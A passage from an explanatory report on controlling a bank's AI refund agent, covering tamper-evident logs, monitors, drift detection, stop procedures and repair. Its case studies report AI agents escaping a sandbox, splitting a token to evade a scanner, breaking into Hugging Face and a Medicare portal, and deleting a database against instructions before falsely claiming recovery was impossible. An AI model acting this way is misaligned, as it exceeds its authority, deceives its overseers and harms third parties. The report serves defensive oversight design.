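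| Result | Allowed by the enforcement point; payment reference from the ledger | What happened? |
| Approval | None needed; above £200, the reviewer's name, decision and the evidence on screen | Who agreed, and knowing what? |

Teams are probably most tempted to leave out the context, because it is bulky. Suppose the agent refunds a charge that a branch has already refunded in cash. Without the context, the auditor can't tell whether the model ignored the branch's record or never received it. The bank would have to fix the model or its prompt in the first case and the harness in the second.

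The log also needs the model's actual output, because rerunning the agent may not reproduce it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replaying tasks in which a model had misbehaved. OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat the action, partly because of randomness and partly because nobody can rebuild the original environment perfectly.

Even a complete log can be hard to use. CyberScoop reports that the cyber agencies behind the *Careful adoption* guidance consider agents' logs hard to parse, which makes it difficult to trace what went wrong. The bank should give each complaint one reference number and attach it to all eight tool calls, the sub-agent's token and the payment in the ledger.

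### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The harness and the enforcement point should write the log, because an agent can misreport its own actions. The agent's credentials shouldn't give access to the log store, and the programs that write to it should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. CyberScoop reports that the agencies warn of deleted audit trails, among other consequences.

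These measures don't stop an administrator from editing the log. A technique called hash chaining makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint, hₙ, covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches. They could recalculate that fingerprint and all the later ones, so the bank should send the latest fingerprint to its internal auditors every night. In *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn’t Edited?*, arksher also says that any tampering should be visible to anyone who holds a checkpoint of the record, and discloses publishing a tool that does this. Hash chaining can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness wrote every entry it should have, so auditors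 still need to compare the log with the payment ledger.

The bank must also decide what happens when the log store fails. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a monitoring system, RiskGate, that ignores logging errors so that they never affect a decision. If the refund agent worked this way, it could pay out money and leave no record of why. It would be safer for the harness to log each payment request before paying and to block the payment if logging fails.

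### Storage and privacy

Storage costs little for this agent. If the material for one complaint takes up 100 kilobytes, 2,000 complaints a day produce 200 megabytes, or about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. An agent that works for days on one task could produce far more, especially if the harness saves the whole context at every step.

Privacy is the bigger problem, because people who have no access to customers' accounts may be able to read those customers' data in the log. If the bank uses an outside company's model as a monitor, that company receives the data too.

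Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government agencies to set retention periods for their agents' memory and ways to purge it, and the bank should do the same for its logs. It could keep the decisions for years but delete the complaints and account details once the customer can no longer dispute the refund. Deleting this private material from a log entry would break the hash chain, so the bank should store the material elsewhere and put only a fingerprint of it in the entry. The bank should mix a random value into each fingerprint and delete that value along with the material. Otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint.

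### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor (invented examples) | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: alert if refunds pass £150,000 in a day | Large, sudden losses of a kind the bank foresaw | Anything below the line, and harms nobody thought to count |
| Anomaly detection: alert if today's refunds look unlike last month's | The gang, if 300 claims come from new accounts instead of the usual 20 | Harm already present last month, or harm that grows slowly |
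| A second model that reads whole trajectories | A refund that follows a hidden instruction in a complaint | Facts outside the trajectory, such as a cash refund that nobody recorded |
| Sampled human audit | A badly written refund rule, or a problem nobody imagined | Rare events, and anything that needs an answer within the hour |

Thresholds and anomaly detection need little computation and can run on every refund, but they check only counts and amounts, which can look normal even when an agent has done something wrong. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and couldn't undo the removal. One removal probably looks ordinary in a booking system's statistics. A second model that compared the user's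 request with the assistant's actions would have been more likely to notice it.

Marín and Chaudhary object that model-based monitors add delay and expense, and that someone has to check the monitor. Deciding what the monitor should read is also hard. Claude Code's classifier doesn't read tool results, but a monitor for the refund agent has to read them, including any hostile text they contain, to notice that the agent has overlooked an earlier refund. The agent's written reasoning can also be useful evidence, but it may omit or misstate what led to an action, so a monitor can't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that the action is safe.

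Human auditors can estimate how much harm the monitors miss by reading a random sample of unflagged tasks, but the sample must be very large. If staff read 95 unflagged tasks a day for 20 days and found nothing harmful, the bank could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one unflagged task in 630 was harmful. Up to three harmful tasks a day could still go unflagged. Planted test cases can measure the miss rate with far less reading.

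### Why most alerts are false

Harmful tasks are rare, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one refund task in 1,000 is harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful tasks and 2% of harmless ones. Two of the day's 2,000 tasks are harmful, and the monitor flags 1.8 of them on average. It also flags 2% of the 1,998 harmless tasks, which is about 40. The share of alerts that are real is therefore:

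1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 40) ≈ 4%

Reviewing the 42 alerts at two minutes each takes 84 minutes a day, which is manageable for the bank. But a reviewer who has dismissed 22 false alarms in a row is quite likely to dismiss the real alert that follows.

Even if the monitor flagged every harmful task, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 5%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 31%, but a single monitor may not be able to do this without missing more harmful tasks. The bank can instead run a second, closer check on flagged tasks before a person reviews them.

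| Design (invented figures) | Harmful tasks reaching a person each day | False alarms reaching a person each day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor: flags 90% of harmful tasks, 2% of harmless ones | 1.80 | 40 | 4% |
| The same monitor, then a check that passes on 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | 1.62 | 4 | 29% |
| A looser monitor (98% and 10%), then a stricter check (95% and 5%) | 1.86 | 10 | 16% |

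The second design gives the reviewer a much better queue, but it nearly doubles the number of harmful tasks missed, from 0.20 a day to 0.38. The third catches more harm than the single monitor and still sends the reviewer only 12 alerts a day. Its closer check covers about 200 trajectories a day instead of 42, which is a small load if software does it. Claude Code's classifier also works in two such stages.

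These figures depend on the two checks making different mistakes. If the closer check in the second design is the same model reading the same log, it may wrongly flag the same harmless tasks. If it forwarded half the false alarms instead of a tenth, only 7.5% of the alerts would be real. Giving the closer check different evidence, such as the card processor's record of the charge, should help.

The bank can also look where harm is more common. Suppose 100 of the day's tasks, including one of the two harmful ones, come from accounts less than a month old. If the original monitor covered only those 100, about 31% of its alerts would be real. But it would miss the other harmful task, so it would be better to monitor every task and read the alerts from new accounts first.

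Running many monitors at once raises the chance of a false alarm. If the bank tests five groups of customers for unequal treatment, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Marín and Chaudhary use a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each test would then have a 1% chance of a false alarm, but real differences would be harder to detect.

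### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's account, published on 20 July, describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one case, staff told it to post an experiment's results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, then submitted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

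In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole string. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that read the whole trajectory would almost certainly have caught this, but a check on each action separately had no complete token to match.

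OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It gave users a clearer view of each session and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. That suits a researcher who can inspect their own session. A bank should instead send the alert to someone with no stake in finishing the task, which rules out a customer who wants a refund.

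OpenAI tested the monitoring system by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out before doing any damage. A bank would learn too little from near misses if it rated them by their outcome.

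OpenAI then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but OpenAI hasn't published a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of cases it replayed. It tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had inspired them, which probably makes them look more effective than they are. It had also retrained the model, so the lack of reported incidents can't be credited to the monitor alone, and OpenAI might not know about a circumvention that the monitor missed. The monitor's first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

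Monitoring also has to cover test systems. In its July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate describes an OpenAI test of cyber capability in which models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off some of the safeguards it uses in deployment, so the incident doesn't show how often this would happen in normal service. But a test copy of the refund agent could do real damage if it could reach the live payment system.

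### Drift and re-approval

An agent that worked well when the bank approved it can get worse without anyone changing its code. Its supplier may update the model, an employee may reword the prompt, or a new credit card may bring unfamiliar complaints. Engineers call such changes drift. Marín and Chaudhary add that attackers gradually learn the limits and thresholds set for old conditions go out of date.

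One way to detect drift is to compare recent behaviour with a reference period. Marín and Chaudhary use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the differences across categories of behaviour:

D = Σ p(k) log₂ [p(k) ÷ q(k)]

Here p(k) is the recent share of category k and q(k) is its share in the reference period. D is zero if the shares have not changed. Suppose 60% of the refund agent's payments are normally up to £50, 35% are between £50 and £200, and 5% are larger. The day after a model update, the shares are 50%, 42% and 8%, which gives D ≈ 0.033. With 2,000 refunds, D would exceed about 0.003 by chance on only one day in a hundred, so the bank should investigate.

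The cause may be harmless, such as a shop double-charging for many expensive orders. A real fault can also go undetected, since D would stay at zero if an agent started paying the wrong customers the usual amounts. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* lists other things to monitor, including operating costs, response times and authorisations. A sudden change in response time might be the first sign that a supplier has swapped the model.

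How quickly agents drift is unclear. Marín and Chaudhary cite Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which drift cut task success by 42% and typically began after 73 interactions. They conclude from this and eleven case studies that an agent without adaptive controls will break at least one of its limits within hundreds of operations of the first breakdown. The refund agent could run that many operations within an hour. The evidence doesn't support applying this conclusion to every agent. Rath studied systems of several agents over extended interactions, while each copy of the refund agent handles one complaint in eight tool calls and then stops. If the bank let copies pass notes to one another, they would be more like the systems Rath studied, and his results would be more worrying.

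The bank should require re-approval before it changes the model, prompt, tools, permissions, refund rules or data sources, with more testing for a new model than for a reworded greeting. It should also reopen the approval when it finds any of the following:

- drift that staff can't explain within a day or two;
- a sharp rise in blocked tool calls or in refunds that reviewers refuse;
- a supplier's change that the bank did not expect;
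- a fall in the share of planted cases that the monitors catch.

The monitor needs the same treatment, since it may also run on a supplier's model. If an update raised the monitor's false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, false alarms would double to 80 a day.

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose an asymmetry that seems sensible. Drift, a violation or repeated attempts at the edge of an agent's authority could reduce that authority at once, while any increase would need formal human approval, a time limit and later recertification. They have not tested whether this reduces harm.

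### Estimating the risk that no single action reveals

Marín and Chaudhary want drift to affect each decision as it happens. Their rule allows an action, x, only if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε

S(x) measures how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour. The next three terms estimate risks that nobody can observe from a single action. U(x) is uncertainty caused by drift, and SB(x) is structural bias, meaning unequal treatment of different groups. RG(x) is the "reality gap" between how an action looks by itself and what it means in a sequence. ε is a safety margin. If the refund agent's behaviour had shifted sharply this week, U(x) would rise, and the system might block a refund for Maya that would have passed last week. That could prevent losses, but Maya would be refused because of a problem she had nothing to do with.

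They call this a design principle rather than a theorem. RiskGate calculates a health index from −1 to +1 instead of adding up the terms. The index gives drift a weight of 50%, fairness 30% and the stability of RiskGate's own learning 20%. A separate check on sequences can veto an action whatever the index value.

They work through two invented attacks by hand. In one, someone makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just under a $5,000 approval limit. The drift measure barely moves and the index stays healthy at about 0.91, but the sequence check blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone. The check looks for a pattern that takes only three transfers, but the block also depends on a risk score, which they give only for the fifth. The decisive part is an ordinary rule about past transfers, much like the bank's £400 limit on a customer's seven-day total.

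The other example is a loan agent that gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications, RiskGate forecasts that the health index will reach zero after another 1,219. The agent would breach the fairness limit after only 181 more, but the forecast misses this because good scores for drift and stability offset the fairness problem in the average. In the example, a separate limit on the disparity between groups triggers action in time. The forecast overstates the time left, so its errors are not conservative in a way that helps a bank, although Marín and Chaudhary describe them as conservative. A separate forecast for each limit, which they suggest as an extension, would be better.

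RiskGate can tighten its own limits automatically, but only a person can loosen them, so an attacker can't get them loosened by deceiving the system. The drawback is the extra work a false alarm could create. If one cut the refund agent's approval limit from £200 to £50, another 700 refunds a day would need approval, adding 23 hours of reviewing each day until someone restored the limit.

Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed dangers, but the scoring RiskGate uses to learn its drift threshold penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly. This pushes the threshold towards fewer false alarms and more missed anomalies. They have built the software but report no measured detection rates, false-alarm rates or delays. Tracking drift, bias and sequences separately is useful, but a bank has no evidence yet that RiskGate would do it well.

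### Agents that comply separately and discriminate together

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander's AI lab are concerned with harm that appears only when someone looks at many agents together. Suppose a complaint passes through three agents, each of which can send it to a slow manual queue, and the bank tests that each agent's rates for different customer groups are within 10 percentage points of each other. Each agent sends 10% of customers with short account histories to the queue and 3% of other customers, so it passes with a gap of 7 points. If the agents' decisions are independent, about 27% of the first group and 9% of the second end up in the queue at least once, which is a gap of 18 points.

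Their simulation uses a different mechanism. It has 200 credit-scoring components, which are simple decision rules, not language models. They assess two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy, but one group has thin credit files, so the estimates for it are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

With caution at 0.3, an applicant whose estimate is 0.5 scores 0.41 if the uncertainty is 0.30 and about 0.31 if it is 0.65. The local check tests only whether a component treats applicants with equal scores equally. Every component continues to pass it as shared losses make the components more cautious, even though the gap in approval rates between the groups rises from 0.05 to 0.41.

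De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues then add a monitor that measures the gap across all the components. Whenever the gap exceeds 0.05, the system reduces the authority of some components and corrects the rest, which holds the gap at 0.052. The correction works so well partly because the simulated monitor knows the gap exactly. A real bank would have to estimate it from incomplete information about each customer's group, then weigh the correction against credit losses.

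The simulation is weaker evidence of a collective effect than the paper's title suggests. A single component with the same formula would also approve fewer thin-file applicants, so a test of its approval rates by group could have found the problem. The failure came mainly from a local check that tested for the wrong thing. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this, describing the result as an example of shared signals and uneven data quality, not general proof that groups of agents discriminate.

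Another simulation tests early warning of drift. Its indicator resembles the divergence above but runs from 1, when behaviour matches expectations, down to 0. It gave a median warning of 65 steps before a visible violation, against 12 for a monitor that only counted forbidden actions. Both had a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The simulated agents always rearranged their harmless behaviour for 70 steps before turning to forbidden actions, which accounts for most of the head start. An agent that went straight to a forbidden action would give no such warning.

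The paper measures only these simulations. The larger architecture around them, called ARIA, is a proposal, and the paper doesn't claim that Santander uses it. ARIA would include a register of agents, a map of the data and tools they share, monitoring of outcomes across the whole group, and regular exercises to keep human overseers competent. The map could be useful to a bank fairly soon. If the refund agent, the fraud screen and the lending system all rely on the same customer-risk score, an error in it affects all three, and three teams may each look for a fault in their own agent.

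## Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

When a monitor detects a real fault, the bank has to stop the agent before it pays out much more, then repair the damage already done. There are several ways to stop an agent, and each can leave something running.

### Five ways to stop an agent

| Method | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to stop | The agent's work, if the model complies | Everything, if it doesn't; sub-agents that never receive the message |
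| Pause the harness | New tool calls from that harness | Payments already submitted; programs already started on other machines; automatic retries |
| Revoke credentials | New requests to systems that check the credentials | Tokens that still work until they expire; credentials the agent has copied or created |
| Isolate the agent's machine | Traffic in and out | Programs on the machine itself; jobs the agent has already passed to other systems |
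| Shut everything down | Every program on the machines covered | Machines missing from the list; payments and messages already on their way |

Revoking credentials can take longer to work than people expect. Some systems check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the service that issued it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. In the invented example, the refund tool's tokens last one minute. If the agent were issuing five refunds a minute when staff revoked its access, it could still issue about five more, worth £300 in total.

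A full shutdown is the most thorough option, but it can destroy evidence that exists only in a program's memory. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face describes a more careful approach. When staff found that agents had taken over an internal software server, they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

For the refund agent, staff should first switch off the refund function in the payment system. This blocks refund requests from the agent, its sub-agents and automatic retries, while customers still get replies. Staff can then pause the harness and revoke the credentials. If they suspect that an attacker controls the agent's machine, they should also isolate the machine.

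### Why the stop can't depend on the agent

A request to stop reaches the model only when the harness next gives it something to read. If the agent is waiting for a program that takes an hour, the model may not see the request until the program finishes. Even then, the model may not comply. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

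Messages from other agents can also undermine an agent's decision to stop, but they don't affect a switch in the payment system. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems outside its task, and paused. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline.

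### Choosing a safe state

The bank has to decide in advance what should be true after it stops an agent. For the refund agent, a reasonable set of conditions is: no new refund can go out, the account record shows every refund already paid, no message promises money the bank hasn't sent, and staff have a list of unfinished complaints.

Whether an immediate halt reaches this state depends on when it comes. The agent only reads during its first five tool calls, so if it is halted then, the complaint can go back in the queue. A halt between the payment and the account note risks a second payment, so the stop command should immediately block all new refunds but let copies of the agent that have already paid add the note and send the confirmation.

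If staff suspect an attack, they should also block those last steps and compare the notes with the payment ledger themselves. If each request takes a minute and the agent is issuing five refunds a minute, only about five copies are running when staff stop it, so the comparison takes about ten minutes.

A stop also delays about 83 refunds an hour, and handling them by hand at ten minutes each would take 14 clerks. The bank won't have 14 spare clerks, so it should decide beforehand whose refunds come first, perhaps those of overdrawn customers. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends "graceful degradation", meaning that a system keeps some functions when others fail. The refund agent could keep reading complaints and sending a fixed acknowledgement while refunds are paused.

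### Sub-agents and queued jobs

Operators can't always see the sub-agents an agent creates, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. If the refund agent has already passed Maya's £60 refund to its payments sub-agent, pausing the refund agent alone won't stop the payment.

One remedy is to make each sub-agent renew its permission every minute. Once staff stop the parent agent, the authorisation service refuses further renewals. This works even for sub-agents that nobody has listed, as long as they have no other way to get credentials.

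Jobs can also wait in several places. The complaints queue contains new requests, the payment system may retry a payment that failed, and another program may send out confirmations overnight. Staff should hold these jobs instead of deleting them, because most are legitimate. Before releasing a held refund, software should check that no clerk has paid it in the meantime.

In the first hours of 20 July, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff ended six running workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made and disabled 311 folders used for messages. The day before, agents in a separate test had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. A command to stop every copy of a model works only if the list of copies is complete. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything using the agents' family of models had stopped,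 but it later identified another copy and shut it down on 29 July.

### How much the agent can pay before it stops

The amount at risk is easy to estimate:

exposure = refunds per minute × average refund × minutes until the stop takes effect

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent issue five wrongful £60 refunds a minute. If the bank takes 30 minutes to notice and stop it, the agent pays out 5 × £60 × 30 = £9,000.

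A cap of £1,500 in any ten-minute period would halve this loss. The agent would reach the cap after five minutes. It could not pay any more refunds until the first ones were ten minutes old. In 30 minutes it would reach the cap three times and lose £4,500.

The bank can't lower the cap much further. If refunds paid without a person's approval normally peak at £1,300 in ten minutes, a cap of £1,000 would delay honest customers every day. Refunds that a person has approved shouldn't count towards the cap, because four such refunds of £400 would use it up.

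| Limit (invented example) | Most the agent can lose in 30 minutes | Effect on honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | £9,000 | None |
| £1,500 in any ten minutes, then payments resume | £4,500 | None on a normal day |
| £1,000 in any ten minutes, then payments resume | £3,000 | Delays at every daily peak |
| £1,500 in any ten minutes, then refunds stay off until a person restarts them | £1,500 | A false alarm stops all refunds |
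| One-hour hold on every payment | Nothing, if staff cancel the held payments | Everyone waits an hour |

The fourth option seems best for this agent. It limits the loss to £1,500, and reaching the cap also alerts staff after five minutes. It will sometimes stop refunds unnecessarily, such as when a shop charges hundreds of people twice. Staff could raise the cap temporarily for a known event like that, but the agent must not be able to.

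The cap also has to cover all copies of the agent together. Each copy handles one complaint and pays one refund, so a separate cap for each copy would never take effect.

Caps work badly against slow faults. If the agent paid one wrongful refund a minute on top of its normal work, its refunds would average about £1,160 every ten minutes. That might stay under the cap outside busy periods, and the wrongful refunds would total £86,400 over a full day. A second cap of £100,000 a day on unapproved refunds, which normally total £80,000, would stop the agent only after about 14 hours, when it had already paid out £52,000 in wrongful refunds. The bank has to rely on its monitors to catch such faults sooner.

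### Knight Capital

Automated trading provides a precedent for preset limits and stop procedures. In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran obsolete code that kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In its 2013 order against the firm, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

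Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because those servers began to run the obsolete code too.

The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits before those orders reach the market. Brokers must control these checks directly and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

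Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. The SEC also found that Knight's written procedures gave staff too little guidance on responding to such an incident, and fined the firm $12 million.

The rule doesn't apply to refunds, but a bank could make the same mistake if it wrote a £1,500 cap into a policy document but never built it into the payment system. The bank should also be wary of undoing the latest change before it knows what went wrong.

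### Repairing what the agent has done

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. If the bank restored its account database to the moment before the fault, the wrongful notes would disappear, but so would every legitimate change made since. The money would still be gone, and the restored records would no longer show where it went. Rollback works well for records that only the agent changes, but it is a poor way to undo payments.

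Rolling back an agent to an earlier model, prompt or tool may prevent new mistakes, but it does not undo old ones. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping versions so that operators can return to one that behaved well. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback on simulated robots whose upgraded components had begun to misbehave, and it worked in 79.8% of cases. That result is weak evidence about banking software, but a failure rate of one in five is a good reason to test a rollback before relying on it.

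A compensating action is a new action that offsets an old one. For a wrongful refund, the bank takes the £60 back if it is still in the account, adds a correcting note and writes to the customer. The bank should prepare a compensating action for each tool that changes something. Staff or separate software should carry it out, because the faulty agent may repeat its mistake. Some of the 150 refunds from the 30-minute fault may have been correct, so staff need to check each one before reversing it, which takes five hours at two minutes per refund.

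A staged commit splits an action into a proposal that anyone can cancel and a final step that makes it permanent. The one-hour hold on payments is one example. If the bank stops the agent after 30 minutes, the earliest refund still has 30 minutes left on hold, so staff can cancel all 150. If the bank takes 90 minutes to notice, the refunds from the first 30 minutes have already gone out, and the bank loses £9,000, the same as it would lose in 30 minutes without a hold.

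Backups protect against deleted records only if the agent can't delete the backups too. They need credentials that the agent never holds, and staff need to practise restoring from them.

Some things are beyond repair:

- A message the customer has read. The bank can send a correction, but the customer may already have spent money they thought was coming.
- Disclosed data. The bank can replace a leaked password but can't make a stranger forget someone's spending history.
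- Money the recipient has withdrawn and won't return.
- Deleted records that nobody backed up.
- What other people did in response, such as copying a file the agent had published.

For these, the only real protection is to stop the action before it happens.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose tools write and run software. He had told the agent to make no more changes. On 18 July he reported on X that it had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

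A stop command would have been useless by then because the deletion had finished. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

Lemkin's instruction failed because nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent's false statement about the rollback could also have done lasting harm if he had believed it. Staff who need to know what they can recover should check the database and its backups themselves instead of asking the agent.

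### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face happened during tests with reduced safeguards, but it shows in unusual detail how an organisation can be slow to stop its agents.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the tests; on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
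| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuild it and resume testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
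| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining copy from the same model family |

OpenAI stopped the tests quickly once it understood the problem, but the earlier delays mattered far more. It stopped the tests 23 days after the on-call staff had advised against stopping them, and about eight weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. Those leaders removed the access the agents had used and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

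Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, at OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined only 7 to 13 July. Their independent review therefore doesn't cover the decision of 27 June or the eventual shutdown.

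OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and a severe alert pages someone at any hour. If those paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds. It says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved that monitoring using lessons from the same incident.

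Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but a bank would need shorter deadlines. Two 30-minute periods would let the faulty refund agent pay out £18,000 if payouts had no cap. The bank should also apply the default only to severe alerts. If staff paused refunds for an hour over just two of the 40 or so false alarms its monitor raises each day, they would delay about 167 customers.

After the attack, Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). To find out what needed repair, it used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial models blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model ready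 before an incident. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches someone within minutes on any day.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to disclose an earlier incident. It had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes government documents, released on 23 November, that date the access to the early morning of 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

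OpenAI's security team found the incident during a review of past tests and had recorded it internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the access on Australian time. It took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patient records.

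The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Whoever reports an incident should therefore also confirm that someone responsible has received the report.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, but now thinks it better to tell them "even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)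 reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

A 29-day wait is hard to defend when OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection. Waiting for facts is justified to some extent, since a mistaken warning can cause alarm and waste investigators' time. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Australia is considering a legal duty to report, but a bank can set its own reporting deadline now.

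### A stop drill for the refund agent

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from an agent's compromise. The bank's procedure should specify who does each step and by when.

| Step (invented example) | Who may do it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on a severe alert | The duty officer; if nobody answers, software stops refunds | 5 minutes from the alert |
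| Switch off refunds | Anyone on duty in complaints or fraud | 1 minute from the decision |
| Stop sub-agents, retries and queued jobs | The engineer on call | 15 minutes from the decision |
| Compare account notes with payments | The complaints team | Same day |
| Tell affected customers and companies | The head of complaints | 24 hours, even if facts are missing |
| Restart refunds | The head of complaints and a risk officer, together | Once they know the cause |

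Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. A junior clerk who stops refunds for ten minutes by mistake delays about 14 customers, but one who restarts a faulty agent may lose the bank £300 a minute. The bank should also promise not to punish anyone for an honest false alarm, or staff will hesitate to stop the agent.

To test the procedure, the bank can run a copy of the agent connected to fake accounts and a test ledger. An engineer makes the copy issue five wrongful refunds a minute, without warning and sometimes at night or on a weekend. The engineer also plants a sub-agent, a failed payment due for a retry and a job scheduled for an hour later, because a drill without them would miss the most likely failures. In some drills, the duty officer should deliberately not answer, to test whether the software stops refunds by itself.

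If the alert comes five minutes after the fault begins and staff use all the time they are allowed, the last refund goes out 11 minutes after the fault begins, with £3,300 lost. The cap should already have stopped the agent at £1,500, so the bank should run some drills with the cap switched off to test whether staff can stop the agent without it. In each drill, staff should also restore some deleted test records from a backup and send a test notice to an outside contact, such as the card processor, who has to confirm receipt.

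If the bank passed all 12 monthly drills in a year, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Software can test the switch itself every day on a fake account, which leaves the monthly drills to test the people. A drill should count as a failure if a refund goes out after the deadline, even if the agent would have been right to pay it.

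## Testing the agent and its controls

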